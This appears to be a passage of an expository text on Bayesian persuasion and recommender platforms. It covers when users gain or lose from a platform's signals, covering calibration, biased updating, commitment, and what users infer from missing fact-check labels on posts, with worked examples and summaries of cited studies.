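A classifier that is more accurate overall doesn't always benefit the platform. If the confusion matrices of the old and new classifiers meet the condition in the previous section, the platform can use the new classifier to imitate any policy that the old one allowed. If they don't, Hossain and colleagues show that the switch makes the platform worse off for some payoffs and some prior. They also show that small changes to the classifier have only small effects on the platform's best payoff. Neither theorem implies that the user gets a share of any gain.

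Hossain and colleagues had no suitable public data, so they tested the approach on synthetic examples with three levels of popularity and three of falsehood. They drew the payoffs at random, within some natural restrictions, and assumed that users cared only about popularity. Even with poor classifiers, the platform's best policy reduced misinformation among shared posts by about 10%. The reduction reached about 20% when both error rates were below 15%, and it depended more on the falsehood classifier than on the popularity classifier. The simulations assume rational users who follow the advice, so they can't show whether real users would follow it or whether it would be good for them.

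### What the advice replaces

So far we have compared the advice with giving users no information, but many users will have had something better than that before. Suppose the platform used to show its popularity prediction for every draft, which gave the user a benefit of 0.30 per post. When the platform replaces these predictions with its new advice, the user's benefit falls to 0.

This is consistent with the no-loss result, which requires signals to add to what the user already has. The new advice leaves the user no worse off than silence would, but 0.30 per post worse off than last month. Last month is the more relevant comparison for a user deciding whether to object to the redesign, or a regulator deciding whether to allow it.

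If the user had both the forecast and the advice, they would still get 0.30. The advice wouldn't help them, because the only other thing the platform knows is whether the post is likely to be false, which this user doesn't care about. The platform would get 0.21, a third of what it gets when the user has only its advice. It therefore has a strong motive to remove the forecast. It would do so even if it had no advice to offer, because it gets 0.45 when the user has neither.

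Information from elsewhere protects the user in the same way, as long as they keep using it. An independent popularity forecast that was 80% accurate would guarantee the user 0.10, whatever the platform did. Platforms may not know how good these other sources are, but they can find out. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies a sender that can neither see nor control the receiver's other source of information. The sender gradually learns how informative that source is by varying its own signals and watching how the receiver's actions change.

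### Users who could find out for themselves

A user who is indifferent between two actions has a lot to gain from a little more information. In the sharing example, a perfect popularity check is worth 0.5 to the user when the platform says nothing and 0.75 after the platform advises against sharing. If a check takes time and effort worth 0.6 to the user, they wouldn't check when the platform says nothing, but they would check every post it advised against.

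The platform can prevent this by giving better advice. If it advises against only one in seven of the posts predicted false and popular, the chance that a held-back post would have been popular falls to 20%, and a check is no longer worth 0.6. The platform's payoff falls to 0.61, and the user gains about 0.04 because they could run a check, even though they never do.

Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, establish this more generally. In their model, the receiver hears the sender's signal and can then gather further information of any kind, at a cost that rises with how much it reveals. The sender always has a best policy under which the receiver gathers nothing more, because the sender can supply whatever the receiver would have gone on to learn. The receiver's ability to do research can only hurt the sender. With two states and two actions,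 lowering the cost of research never hurts the receiver, provided the sender gains from persuasion.

When the user has more actions to choose from, the platform can leave them some of the benefit. An example from Matysková and Montes can be pictured as a trader using an investment app. The right direction is equally likely to be up or down, and the trader can buy or sell, a little or a lot, or do nothing. Both want the trade to be in the right direction, but the app prefers a small trade, while a trader who was sure of the direction would trade heavily. If the trader can't do research, the app makes them 87.5% sure of the direction, the most it can without prompting a heavy trade. This raises the trader's payoff from −4 to −2, compared with 0 under full information.

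Now suppose the trader can do research. A trader who is 87.5% sure is on the verge of trading heavily and would find a little research worthwhile. To keep the trade small, the app has to leave the trader less sure than before. The trader still does no research and ends up worse informed. As research gets cheaper, the trader's payoff keeps falling until the app can no longer prevent heavy trades. The app then tells the trader everything it knows.

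Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, find that cheaper checking can hurt users even with two states and two actions. In their model, the sender pays for the information it publishes, and receivers can pay to learn the true state. A receiver who checks after bad news may discover that the true state is good and do what the sender wants, at no expense to the sender. Cheaper checks can therefore lead the sender to publish less. Under some conditions it stops publishing altogether. Receivers then check more often, but not enough to make up for the lost information, so all of them are worse off on average, however much persuading they need, and the sender is worse off too.

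Under different conditions in the same model, letting receivers share their findings more widely makes every type of receiver better off because they spend less effort on checking, although receivers as a whole end up less informed. Even a heavily used fact-checking tool could leave its users worse off, depending on what the platform stops telling them in response.

### When users keep some of the gain

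Users gain most easily when they want what the platform wants. Suppose the user in the sharing example also loses 3 each time they share a false post. The platform now advises against sharing every post it predicts is false, and the user has no reason to object. The platform gets 0.85, misinformation falls to under 5% of shared posts, and the user's expected utility rises from −0.90 to −0.43. Full disclosure would raise it further, to −0.15, because this user would also like to know which true posts will flop.

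When the sender's and receiver's interests only partly agree, it is harder to predict how much the receiver will learn. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a lobbying group that can fund a study for a well-meaning politician. The group's ideal policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy and a fixed goal of its own. The group funds a study that reveals everything if more than half of the weight is on the socially best policy, and funds no study if less than half is. This result doesn't depend on how extreme the group's own goal is. In other settings, closer agreement can even reduce what the receiver learns, because a sender who needs to do less persuading can reveal less.

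Having several options can also help the user. With only two actions, the user gains nothing if the obedience constraint for the non-default action holds with equality, because they are then indifferent between that action and the default. With more actions, the user may be indifferent between the recommended action and a third one while strictly preferring both to the default. The trader in the example above is indifferent between a small trade and a large one, and either is much better than not trading.

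The user's gain can still be tiny. Dughmi and Xu describe an adviser and an investor who must choose between two stocks. Each stock is equally likely to have a low, middling or high short-term return, for example 0, 1.09 or 2. The investor cares only about short-term returns, while the adviser cares about the long term, in which only middling stocks do well. The adviser's best policy is to recommend the middling stock if there is exactly one, and otherwise to pick at random. This raises the chance of a good long-term result from 1/3 to 5/9. The investor's expected short-term return rises from 1.03 to 1.05, compared with 1.47 if the investor knew both stocks' returns in advance.

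Competition between platforms could make users better off, since each platform has to offer users at least as much as they could get elsewhere. In the sharing example, the platform can raise the user's gain from 0 to 0.10 by no longer advising against posts predicted to be false and popular, which lowers its own payoff by 0.06. To raise the user's gain further, it has to warn about true posts that will flop, and each additional 0.10 for the user lowers the platform's payoff by about 0.18. But if losing the user would leave the platform with nothing, even full disclosure is better for it, because it still gets 0.21. Competition between two identical platforms could therefore lead both to full disclosure, but only if users could tell whose advice was better, which could take many posts.

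A sender that can't tell its users apart may also leave them some of the benefit. Arieli, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2024), in *Reputation-based Persuasion Platforms*, study a seller who advises buyers about quality and a platform that controls what the seller knows about them. Suppose half of the products are good, and any buyer who gets a bad one loses 1. A good one is worth 0.2 to picky buyers and 0.6 to keen ones, and the two groups are the same size. If the seller can tell the groups apart, it recommends bad products to each just often enough to leave that group with no gain. Otherwise, it does best by recommending only a fifth of the bad products, so that picky buyers keep buying, and keen buyers gain 0.2 on average. Arieli and colleagues show how a platform can maximize users' average gain by choosing what to reveal to the seller.

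The platform may also be unsure how reliably users respond to its advice. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies platforms that want users to take a particular action, such as buying a product or accepting a trip. If users are perfectly rational, the platform's best policy is to put the same badge on every option above some quality cutoff and reveal the quality of each option below it. The platform sets the cutoff so low that users are only just willing to accept an option with a badge.

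Feng and colleagues then assume that users make mistakes, more often when the options are close in value. An indifferent user accepts only half the time, so a badge that is barely persuasive enough for a perfectly rational user works badly. The platform does better with a narrower, more convincing badge. They prove that the platform should give users more information the less rational they are, and that users are at least as well off under this policy as under the one designed for perfectly rational users.

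The same holds if the platform doesn't know how rational its users are. The best single badge policy then secures at least 89.96% of the payoff the platform could get if it knew, while the policy designed for perfectly rational users might secure only 50%. These percentages don't measure the user's payoff.

Both figures come from the same simple case. Two thirds of products are good and worth 1 to the user, and the rest are bad and worth -2. The policy for perfectly rational users puts a badge on every product, so the badge gives them no information. The safer policy puts it on about 90% of products, leaving out roughly 30% of the bad ones. A user who always chooses the better option then gains about 0.2 per product, out of a possible 0.67.

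In the sharing example, the platform's preferred action depends on the post, so these theorems don't strictly apply, but the platform still has a reason to leave the user some benefit. If an indifferent user follows the advice not to share only half the time, the policy that would otherwise be best earns the platform about 0.54 instead of 0.63. If the same user nearly always follows advice that is worth 0.6 to them, the platform would do better to advise against only the posts it predicts are both false and unpopular, which earns it about 0.57 and gives the user about 0.10.

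Feng and colleagues construct a case in which a user who makes mistakes does better with a less informative policy. This can't happen to someone who always picks the better option.

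## What happens when users misread or overtrust predictions

In the sharing example, the platform's best policy gets the user to hold back about a fifth of their posts and leaves the user with an expected utility of 0. The platform would like them to hold back more, but a user who knows the policy won't. Suppose instead that the user doesn't know the policy and believes the numbers they see.

The platform predicts that 34% of the posts are false. It tells the user that each of these is "25% likely to be popular", although the true figure is 50%, because popularity is unrelated to truth in this example. For the other posts, it gives the correct 50%. A user who believes a post has a 25% chance is just willing to hold it back, so they hold back every post that the platform predicts is false. Holding back each one lowers their utility by 1 on average, and sharing the rest is worth 0, so their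 expected utility falls from 0 to −0.34. The platform's payoff rises to 0.85, the most it could get with these classifiers.

The no-loss result doesn't protect this user, because their belief after a signal isn't the true posterior. The one visible clue is that the stated probabilities average 41.5%, although half of the user's posts are popular. But the platform could remove this clue by claiming 63% for the posts it predicts are true. The stated probabilities would then average 50%, and the user would act exactly as before.

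### Calibration in place of a known policy

Few users will ever see a platform's signalling policy or its confusion matrices, but they need neither if its scores are calibrated. If posts with a score of 25% are popular 25% of the time, the score is the true posterior probability. Users who believe the score therefore interpret the signal correctly, and the no-loss result applies whatever the platform's goal is.

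Real scores are rarely perfectly calibrated, so it matters how much harm an error can do. In the first version of the example, the score is off by 25 points on 34% of posts and right on the rest, so the calibration error is 0.34 × 0.25 = 0.085. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a user who trusts the score loses at most twice this error compared with what they would get if someone corrected every score to its true frequency. Hu and Wu credit this bound to Kleinberg and colleagues (2023).

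To prove the bound, suppose the score is q and the true probability is p. The user takes the action that is best at q, and their loss is the gap in expected payoff at p between the best action there and the one they took. At q this gap is zero or negative, so the loss is at most the change in the gap as the probability moves from q to p. Each action's expected payoff changes by at most 1 as the probability goes from 0 to 1, so between q and p it changes by at most |p − q|, and the gap changes by at most 2 × |p − q|. Averaging over the scores gives the bound.

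The limit on the loss grows in proportion to the range of payoffs. The sharing user's payoffs run from −2 to 1, a range of 3, so the limit is 2 × 3 × 0.085 = 0.51, and the actual loss of 0.34 is within it. For this user, the gap between the payoffs from sharing and holding back changes by 4 per unit of probability, rather than the 6 used in the general limit, which gives a tighter limit of 4 × 0.085 = 0.34. The loss equals this tighter limit because the platform set its false score at the user's threshold, so the error was no larger than needed to change the user's choice.

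A large calibration error can also be harmless. Hu and Wu describe a forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and a 60% chance on the other half. It actually rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, so the calibration error is 0.2. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is at least 50% likely would make the same choices if they knew the true probabilities, so they lose nothing. Hu and Wu propose a different measure, which is the most a user could lose by trusting the forecasts, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. This loss can be as small as the square of the calibration error. Hu and Wu also give a forecasting method that, as forecasts accumulate, reduces this loss faster than any method can reduce the calibration error, even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

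Calibration doesn't measure how useful a score is. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that a predictor that always gives the overall average is perfectly calibrated. In the sharing example, it would give every post a score of 50%, which is no more informative than giving no score.

They also caution that calibration holds on average over a population, so a predictor of disease risk can be calibrated overall and still be wrong for patients with a particular medical history. The same could happen to the sharing user. Suppose a score of 20% is correct on average, but the true figure is 15% for nine users in ten and 65% for the tenth. If everyone holds back the posts with this score, nine in ten gain 0.4 per post and the tenth loses 1.6. The average gain is 0.2, so an audit of the whole platform would find nothing wrong. *Multicalibration*,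 a stricter standard, requires calibration within each of many subgroups. It would catch this case if those subgroups included the right one.

### Where a platform would spend an allowed error

A regulator or the users might tolerate a small calibration error, since some error is unavoidable. A self-interested platform could then deliberately miscalibrate its predictions up to that limit. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) studies this problem. In its model, the platform sees information about each case and announces a probability, which the user believes. The platform may choose any predictor whose calibration error stays within a fixed limit.

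In the sharing example, an error budget lets the platform advise against more of the posts it predicts are false and popular while still saying "25%". Without one, it can do no better than its best policy from the previous section.

| Allowed calibration error | Predicted false and popular posts held back | Platform | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 41% | 0.69 | −0.08 |
| 0.04 | 59% | 0.74 | −0.16 |
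| 0.085 | 100% | 0.85 | −0.34 |

Each additional 0.01 of allowed error lowers the user's payoff by 0.04 and raises the platform's by about 0.025. The platform's payoff reaches its maximum at an allowed error of 0.085, and further error doesn't raise it.

Feng and Tang also prove where the errors will fall when the platform's payoff depends only on the user's action, as it does for a seller who just wants a sale. Predictions in a middle range are exactly right. Any wrong predictions below this range are too low, and any wrong ones above it are too high. This makes sense because the platform needs calibration error only to make its predictions more extreme. It can move them towards the average without any error, by mixing strong cases with weak ones and announcing the true average of the mixture.

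Researchers have found similar patterns in neural networks that nobody designed to mislead, so an exaggerated score is weak evidence of manipulation. Feng and Tang suggest that their theorem may help explain these patterns if the training objective is treated as the platform's payoff.

Feng and Tang construct a case in which users do not become steadily worse off as the allowed error grows. There are three kinds of event, with success rates of about 10%, 85% and 100%, and the middle kind is twice as common as each of the others. The user can choose a safe action, either of two moderately risky ones, or a gamble that is very rewarding if success is certain and ruinous otherwise. With no allowed error, the platform mixes the 85% and 100% cases and calls them all 90%, because it prefers what the user does at 90% to what they do at 85%. The user never learns which cases are certain and gets a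 payoff of 0.

The platform uses the first 0.025 of error on the 10% cases, telling the user that success is almost impossible. This lowers the user's expected utility to about −0.25. It uses the next 0.025 to report the 85% cases as 90%. It then no longer needs the certain cases to raise the average to 90%, so it can reveal them, which it also prefers. The user takes the gamble when it is sure to succeed, and their expected utility rises to about 2.2. If the allowed error exceeds 0.05, the platform starts to call some uncertain cases certain, and the user's expected utility falls to minus infinity.

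The ruinous gamble makes this an extreme example, and Hu and Wu's bound does not limit users' losses when payoffs have no lower limit. Still, a strict ban on exaggeration could plausibly push a platform towards vague predictions, which are worse for some users than exaggerated ones.

### Forecasters who pass the test and say less than they know

Users can check calibration themselves if they see enough outcomes. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2026) model a forecaster who announces a probability every period to a user who keeps a record. The user believes the next forecast as long as past forecasts match past frequencies closely enough. Otherwise, the user ignores the forecasts until the record improves, and the forecaster incurs a penalty in the meantime.

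Jain and Perchet give the example of a place where tomorrow's weather is the same as today's 80% of the time. An honest forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. Over ten days, this record passes the test, while a forecaster who says 100% and 0% fails. A forecaster who says 60% and 40%, and deliberately swaps the two after some of the rainy and dry days, also passes, because it rains on 60% of the days with the higher forecast. Jain and Perchet prove that, for processes whose statistics are stable over time, a forecaster can pass in the long run with any blurred version of the honest forecasts, and with nothing else.

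If the penalty for failing the calibration test is high enough, the forecaster's best long-run payoff equals that of a sender who could commit to a policy in advance. The test therefore substitutes for commitment. It stops the forecaster from lying about the odds but lets them choose how much to reveal.

Jain and Perchet apply this to a financial platform that forecasts whether the market will be in a high or low state. The state stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.95, so honest forecasts of a high state would be 5% and 95%. The platform benefits from a reputation for precision, but also from vague forecasts, which keep people on the site longer. For suitable weights on these two benefits, the calibrated forecasts that serve the platform best are 15% and 85%. It produces them by swapping the two on one day in nine.

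A user who invests only when the forecast is above 50% will be right on 85% of days, compared with 95% under honest forecasts and 50% if they always took the same action. Jain and Perchet prove that users who trust calibrated forecasts have no *regret* in the long run, meaning that no fixed action would have served them better. This is the no-loss result in another form, with the best fixed action as the no-signal baseline. The guarantee is modest, because a user in this market who ignored the platform and assumed each day would be like the one before would be right 95% of the time.

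Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can still pass the calibration test by adjusting forecasts in response to past results. Knowledge helps Jain and Perchet's forecaster mainly by providing more information to choose from when deciding what to blur. Some users might skip the test and learn by trial and error, mostly avoiding actions that have done clearly worse in the past. Against many such users, the forecaster can do at least as well as against users who test, and sometimes better.

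The score in the sharing example is harder to test than a rain forecast. Users can see whether it rains even if they don't take an umbrella, but a user who holds back a post never finds out whether it would have been popular. Someone who always holds back posts falsely scored at 25% will therefore never see evidence that the score is wrong. To test it, they would have to share some of those posts. If the score were right, they would lose nothing by doing so, since they would be indifferent between sharing and holding back at 25%. Out of 20 such posts, about 10 would be popular. If the true chance were 25%, the probability of 10 or more being popular would be only about 1.4%.

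### Calibration for the decision at hand

Full calibration requires every score to be right on average, but a user with two options may need much less. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker condition, *decision calibration*, which requires predictions to be right on average over all the cases in which the user takes a given action.

For example, suppose a platform scores some posts at 10% and an equal number at 20%, but the first group actually has a 20% chance of becoming popular and the second a 10% chance. The calibration error on these posts is 0.1. The sharing user holds back posts with either score, which is the right choice because their average chance of popularity is 15%, as the scores imply. A user with a threshold of 15% would instead share the posts with a 10% chance and hold back those with a 20% chance. Whether predictions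 are decision-calibrated therefore depends on the users and their payoffs.

Tang and colleagues prove that a user who trusts decision-calibrated predictions can't do better by following a rule such as "whenever I would hold back, share instead". If the calibration is slightly off, the gain from such a rule is at most proportional to the calibration error, the number of actions and how sharply payoffs depend on the outcome. With no error, this result reduces to the obedience constraint, so the user does at least as well as in the no-signal baseline.

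The user doesn't need a prior, and the platform doesn't need to know the full distribution of cases. It can learn suitable predictions from past data, and the amount it needs doesn't depend on the number of kinds of case. Tang and colleagues show that, with a single user, the platform can do about as well as a sender who knows the whole distribution and sends signals from the same class of predictors. The condition can therefore protect users without reducing the platform's power to persuade them.

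### Reacting too little or too much

Many people who understand a signal still don't update by Bayes' rule. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, consider users who give a signal too little weight, as people often do with advice from algorithms. After a signal, such a user ends up somewhere between the prior and the true posterior. In symbols, with μ for the prior, ρ for the true posterior and k for the strength of the reaction, the user's belief is

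b = kρ + (1 − k)μ

A user with a k of 1 updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and a user with a k close to 0 hardly updates them. Pan and colleagues prove that a signal never makes these users worse off on average, however the platform designs it.

To see why, let G(x) be the expected gain, at belief x, from taking the action the user chooses after the signal instead of the default action. G is linear in the belief, and rearranging the formula for b gives

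G(ρ) = (1/k) × G(b) − ((1 − k)/k) × G(μ)

The user chose the action because it looked at least as good as the default at b, so G(b) is zero or positive. The default is best at the prior, so G(μ) is zero or negative. When k is between 0 and 1, both terms on the right are therefore zero or positive, and so is the true gain, G(ρ). If moving part of the way from the prior to the truth makes another action look at least as good as the default, moving the rest of the way cannot make it look worse.

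When k is greater than 1, the user overreacts and the proof fails. With k = 2, the formula becomes G(ρ) = ½G(b) + ½G(μ). The second term now counts against the chosen action and can outweigh the first.

Overreacting to predictions can leave the sharing user worse off. Suppose the user receives one of two equally likely signals, with true posteriors of 0.35 and 0.65, but reads them as 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.2 they hold the post back, expecting a gain of G(b) = 0.2. Holding back at the prior of 0.5 would lose 1, and the true posterior of 0.35 is halfway between 0.2 and 0.5, so the true gain is ½ × 0.2 − ½ × 1 = −0.4. This happens with half of all posts, so the user's expected utility falls from 0 to −0.2. The user is worse off even though their beliefs are Bayes-plausible, meaning that they average to the prior.

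The same user could also be applying Bayes' rule correctly but be wrong about the classifier's accuracy. Posteriors of 0.35 and 0.65 would be correct for a classifier that is 65% accurate, and 0.2 and 0.8 for one that is 80% accurate. Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, cites Bohren and Hauser's general result that many biased ways of updating lead to the same beliefs as Bayes' rule with a mistaken model. So an advertisement that overstates a classifier's accuracy can do the same damage as a bias in the user's reasoning.

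If the platform knows how strongly the user reacts, it will adjust its advice. The next table gives the results of its best policy in the sharing example.

| Strength of reaction (k) | True chance of popularity after "don't share" | Platform | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.72 | −0.13 |

The stubborn user does better than the perfectly rational one because the platform has to offer stronger evidence to persuade them, and stronger evidence is worth more to the user. If the platform mistook this user for a rational one, they would ignore its advice and get 0. Pan and colleagues note that users can also gain when a platform doesn't know their bias, so there is no general rule about whether users are better off when the platform knows it.

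A platform can learn the value of k from what the user does. Evidence that is stronger than necessary reduces the platform's payoff only slightly, but evidence that is too weak has no effect. Pan and colleagues therefore have the platform start with strong evidence and weaken it in small steps until the user stops responding. The platform's total loss from not knowing k at the start grows extremely slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of interactions. A later section discusses how platforms might also exploit predictable errors.

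The guarantee for users who underreact also depends on the signal arriving all at once. Take a user with k = 0.5 who starts at 50%. The first message raises the true posterior to 90%, and the user moves to 70%. A second message brings the true posterior back to 50%. Starting from 70%, Bayes' rule would take the user to about 21%, so going half of the way takes them to about 45%, below where they started. If their threshold were 48%, they would change their action even though the two messages cancel out. A platform could arrange its messages so that users only ever changed their action in this way, and they would then lose on average. Kobayashi shows that a sender can sometimes gain by splitting information into steps when users underreact, but not when they follow Bayes' rule.

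### Wrong priors

In an earlier example, warnings from a 90% accurate classifier hurt a user who believed that half of their posts would be popular when the true figure was 80%. The warnings help a user who makes the opposite mistake. Suppose the user still believes that half of their posts would be popular, but the true figure is 20%. Without warnings, they share everything and get −0.6, whereas a user who knew the true figure would hold everything back and get −0.4. With warnings, both users make the same choices and get 0.06, so the mistaken user gains 0.66 and the well-informed one gains 0.46. People with mistaken beliefs therefore don't always have reason to be wary of signals. The user in the earlier example was hurt after being too pessimistic about their posts, and had been making the right choice without the warnings.

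The platform's wording also matters. If it told the pessimistic user the true figure, "31% likely to be popular", rather than only warning them, the user would share the post and their expected utility would stay at 0.6 instead of falling to 0.54. The user's prior does no harm if they replace it with a number that is right for their own posts.

Some people know the right prior but give it too little weight once they hear something new. Psychologists call this *base-rate neglect*. In Kobayashi's version, the user raises the prior odds to a power below 1 before applying the evidence, which pulls the belief towards 50%. Even a message that carries no information can then do harm. Suppose a user's posts are popular 20% of the time, so the odds are 1 to 4. With a power of one half, the odds after such a message become 1 to 2, and the user thinks the chance is one in three. They share a post they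 would otherwise have held back, and their expected utility falls from −0.4 to −0.6.

Kobayashi uses the prosecutor and judge again to show how a sender can benefit from this. If the judge neglects base rates with the same power of one half, a first report with no information raises the judge's belief in guilt from 30% to about 40%. The prosecutor then needs less evidence in the second report to bring it to 50%. For any power between 0 and 1, the prosecutor gets more convictions with two reports than with one.

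### Choosing with errors

A user with correct beliefs may still choose the wrong action by mistake, and, as the previous section mentioned, such a user can do better with a less informative policy. Feng and colleagues show this in an example with three states and two actions. Action A yields 5 in the first state and 3 in the second, action B yields 4 in the third, and all other payoffs are 0. The third state has probability 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. Each additional unit of difference between the two actions' expected payoffs doubles the odds that the user chooses the better one.

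If the platform reveals the state exactly, the user picks the right action about 97% of the time in the first state and 89% in the second. If it reveals only that the state is "first or second", the average difference is 4, and the user is right 94% of the time in both. The gain in the second state slightly outweighs the loss in the first, so the vaguer policy gives the user a higher expected payoff, 3.765 instead of 3.761. The difference is tiny, and either policy is much better than no signal, which would give 2.

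The same kind of error can take users below the no-signal baseline. Suppose that the sharing user's odds of choosing correctly are about 55 to 1 when the options' expected utilities differ by 1, as they do at the prior, and smaller when the options are closer. With no signal, the user shares 98% of posts and gets an expected utility of about −0.02. The blurred warning policy from the first section covers three quarters of posts and lowers their chance of popularity to 37%. Sharing these posts is still the better choice, but only by 0.47, so the user wrongly holds back 13% of them. Expected utility drops to about −0.05. The blurred warnings, which were useless to a careful user, hurt this one by making an easy decision harder without improving it. The plain warnings would still help, raising this user's expected utility to about 0.27.

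### When the platform can't commit

A platform that hasn't committed to a policy will send whatever message suits it after seeing its predictions. A rational user expects this and, in equilibrium, interprets each message according to how the platform actually uses it. The user's beliefs are therefore the true posteriors, and the no-loss result still holds. Without commitment, the user may get less information, but they can't end up worse off than with no signal.

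In the sharing example, the user ends up with no useful information. If "don't share" had any influence, the platform would send it about every post it predicts is false. Half of those posts would be popular, so the user would be wrong to obey. The user therefore ignores the message and shares everything. The platform gets 0.45 instead of the 0.63 it could get with commitment, and the user gets 0 in both cases.

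Naive users have no such defence, since they take the message to mean what it says.

| Situation | Platform | User |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment, rational user | 0.63 | 0 |
| No commitment, rational user | 0.45 | 0 |
| No commitment, user who believes every score | 0.85 | −0.34 |
| No commitment, user who believes only calibrated scores | 0.63 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the user can check calibration exactly and that the platform has too much to lose by failing the check. For this reason, Feng and Tang describe calibration as a weak form of commitment. The platform can make its predictions however it likes, as long as the scores match the outcomes. With the check, the trusting user is 0.34 better off, and the platform gets more than it could from a rational user who has no reason to believe it.

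A real platform will have both rational and naive users, and may send them the same messages. The rational users ignore the false "25%" and are no worse off. Even if only one user in ten believes it, the platform averages 0.49 instead of 0.45, so it gains by continuing to lie.

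## Content labels and what users infer from them

Labels can mislead users even when every label is correct, because users also draw conclusions from posts without one. If a platform labels some false posts, users have slightly more reason to believe an unlabeled post. How much more depends on how many false posts the platform misses, which users rarely know.

### What a missing label tells the user

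Suppose 30% of posts are false and the platform labels a fifth of those, with no false alarms. Out of every 100 posts, 6 carry a label and all 6 are false. Of the other 94, 24 are false, so

P(false | no label) = 24/94 ≈ 25.5%

A missing label should therefore lower the user's estimate only from 30% to about 25.5%. The estimate would fall to 17.6% if the platform caught half of the false posts, and to 4.1% if it caught 90%.

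Users can't tell from the share of posts with labels whether a platform catches all false posts or only some of them. Labels on 6% of posts could mean that 30% of posts are false and the platform catches a fifth of them, or that only 6% are false and the platform catches them all. A user who assumes the platform catches them all will believe every post without a label.

Whether this mistake harms a user depends on their payoffs. Suppose a user gains 1 by sharing a true post, loses L by sharing a false one, and gets 0 by not sharing. They should share a post if the chance it is false is at most 1/(1 + L). The table gives the average payoff per post for three such users.

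| Loss from sharing a false post | Highest acceptable chance of falsehood | No labels | Labels, read correctly | Labels, user thinks 10% of unlabelled posts are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2.5 | 29% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 20% | 0 | 0 | −0.26 |

Only the most cautious user loses. They should share nothing, since even unlabelled posts carry a 25.5% risk and their limit is 20%, but they think the risk is 10% and share every unlabelled post. The other two misjudge the risk just as badly, but they would share the unlabelled posts even if they knew the true risk. Users are therefore harmed when they infer more safety from a missing label than the true 25.5% risk justifies and their limit lies between the risk they believe and the true one. Users who infer too little from a missing label may miss some of the benefit, but they can't lose on average, for the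 same reason as the people who underreact in the previous section.

### The implied truth effect

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named and tested this inference in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In their model, a user starts with beliefs about whether a headline is true, how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it, and how often fact-checkers make mistakes. A user who applies Bayes' rule then believes headlines with warnings less and headlines without warnings more.

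In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans recruited online each saw 12 true and 12 false headlines. For one group, 6 of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. The other group saw no tags. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. It also raised the perceived accuracy of untagged headlines, from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. This increase, the implied truth effect, was about a third as large as the decrease for tagged headlines.

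On average, participants seem to have inferred too little from a missing tag. Half of the headlines were false, and half of the false ones had tags. Someone who knew only this about the headlines should have lowered the chance that an untagged one was false from 50% to 33%, but the ratings moved by only about 0.01. The comparison is rough, because the ratings aren't probabilities and participants didn't know the proportions. Some participants inferred too much. Of those asked, 21.5% thought that fact-checkers had verified the untagged headlines.

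The second experiment used a much more visible stamp, the word "FALSE" in red, and 1,568 social media users indicated which headlines they would consider sharing. The instructions explained that fact-checkers had checked 75% of the headlines and described how the stamps worked.

| Headlines | Would share, no stamps | Would share, "FALSE" stamps in use |
|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | 29.8% | 16.1% |
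| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% |

Here the chance that an unstamped headline was false fell from 50% to 20%, so participants had good reason to trust it more. Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the inference "is actually perfectly rational".

The stamps reduced overall sharing of false headlines from 29.8% to about 21% because three quarters of those headlines were stamped. If the effects on stamped and unstamped headlines stayed the same size, stamping fewer than about 32% of false headlines would increase overall sharing of them. Users who knew that so few were stamped should react less to a missing stamp, but a real platform is unlikely to tell them.

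A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on three quarters of the true headlines. This removed the implied truth effect and slightly reversed it. When checkers mark everything they check, an unmarked headline is one that nobody has checked. In the example above, if the platform checked a random fifth of all posts and marked each as true or false, 30% of the unmarked ones would be false, the same as before. The most cautious user, who gained nothing from warnings alone, would share the posts marked true and gain 0.14 per post. However, checkers have to spend much of their time on posts that turn out to be true.

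Later studies have produced mixed results on how far the effect extends. It appeared again in one experiment with labels on AI-generated images, discussed below, but Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover when they labelled headlines as AI-generated.

### Warnings from fact-checkers

There is much stronger evidence that warnings reduce belief in the posts that carry them. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, in which labels appeared on a high proportion of the false posts. Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organization, reports in *Fact-checking works* (2024) that, on average, the labels cut belief in false posts by 27.6% and intentions to share them by 24.7%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

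Someone who really thought that fact-checkers' verdicts were no better than chance would have no reason to react to the labels. So either most of the distrustful participants gave the verdicts some weight, or the labels prompted them to look harder at the post. Neither response would hurt them if the labels were accurate. But the experiments labelled most of the false posts, so they are weaker evidence about a platform that labels few of them.

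Users should care who issued a warning only to the extent that the source affects how often the warning is right. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes mixed evidence on whether the source makes a difference. In one study it covers, Yaqub and colleagues found that labels from fact-checkers deterred people from sharing false stories more than labels from news media, the public or AI did. If an AI system were as accurate as the fact-checkers, users who gave its labels less weight would lose some of the benefit.

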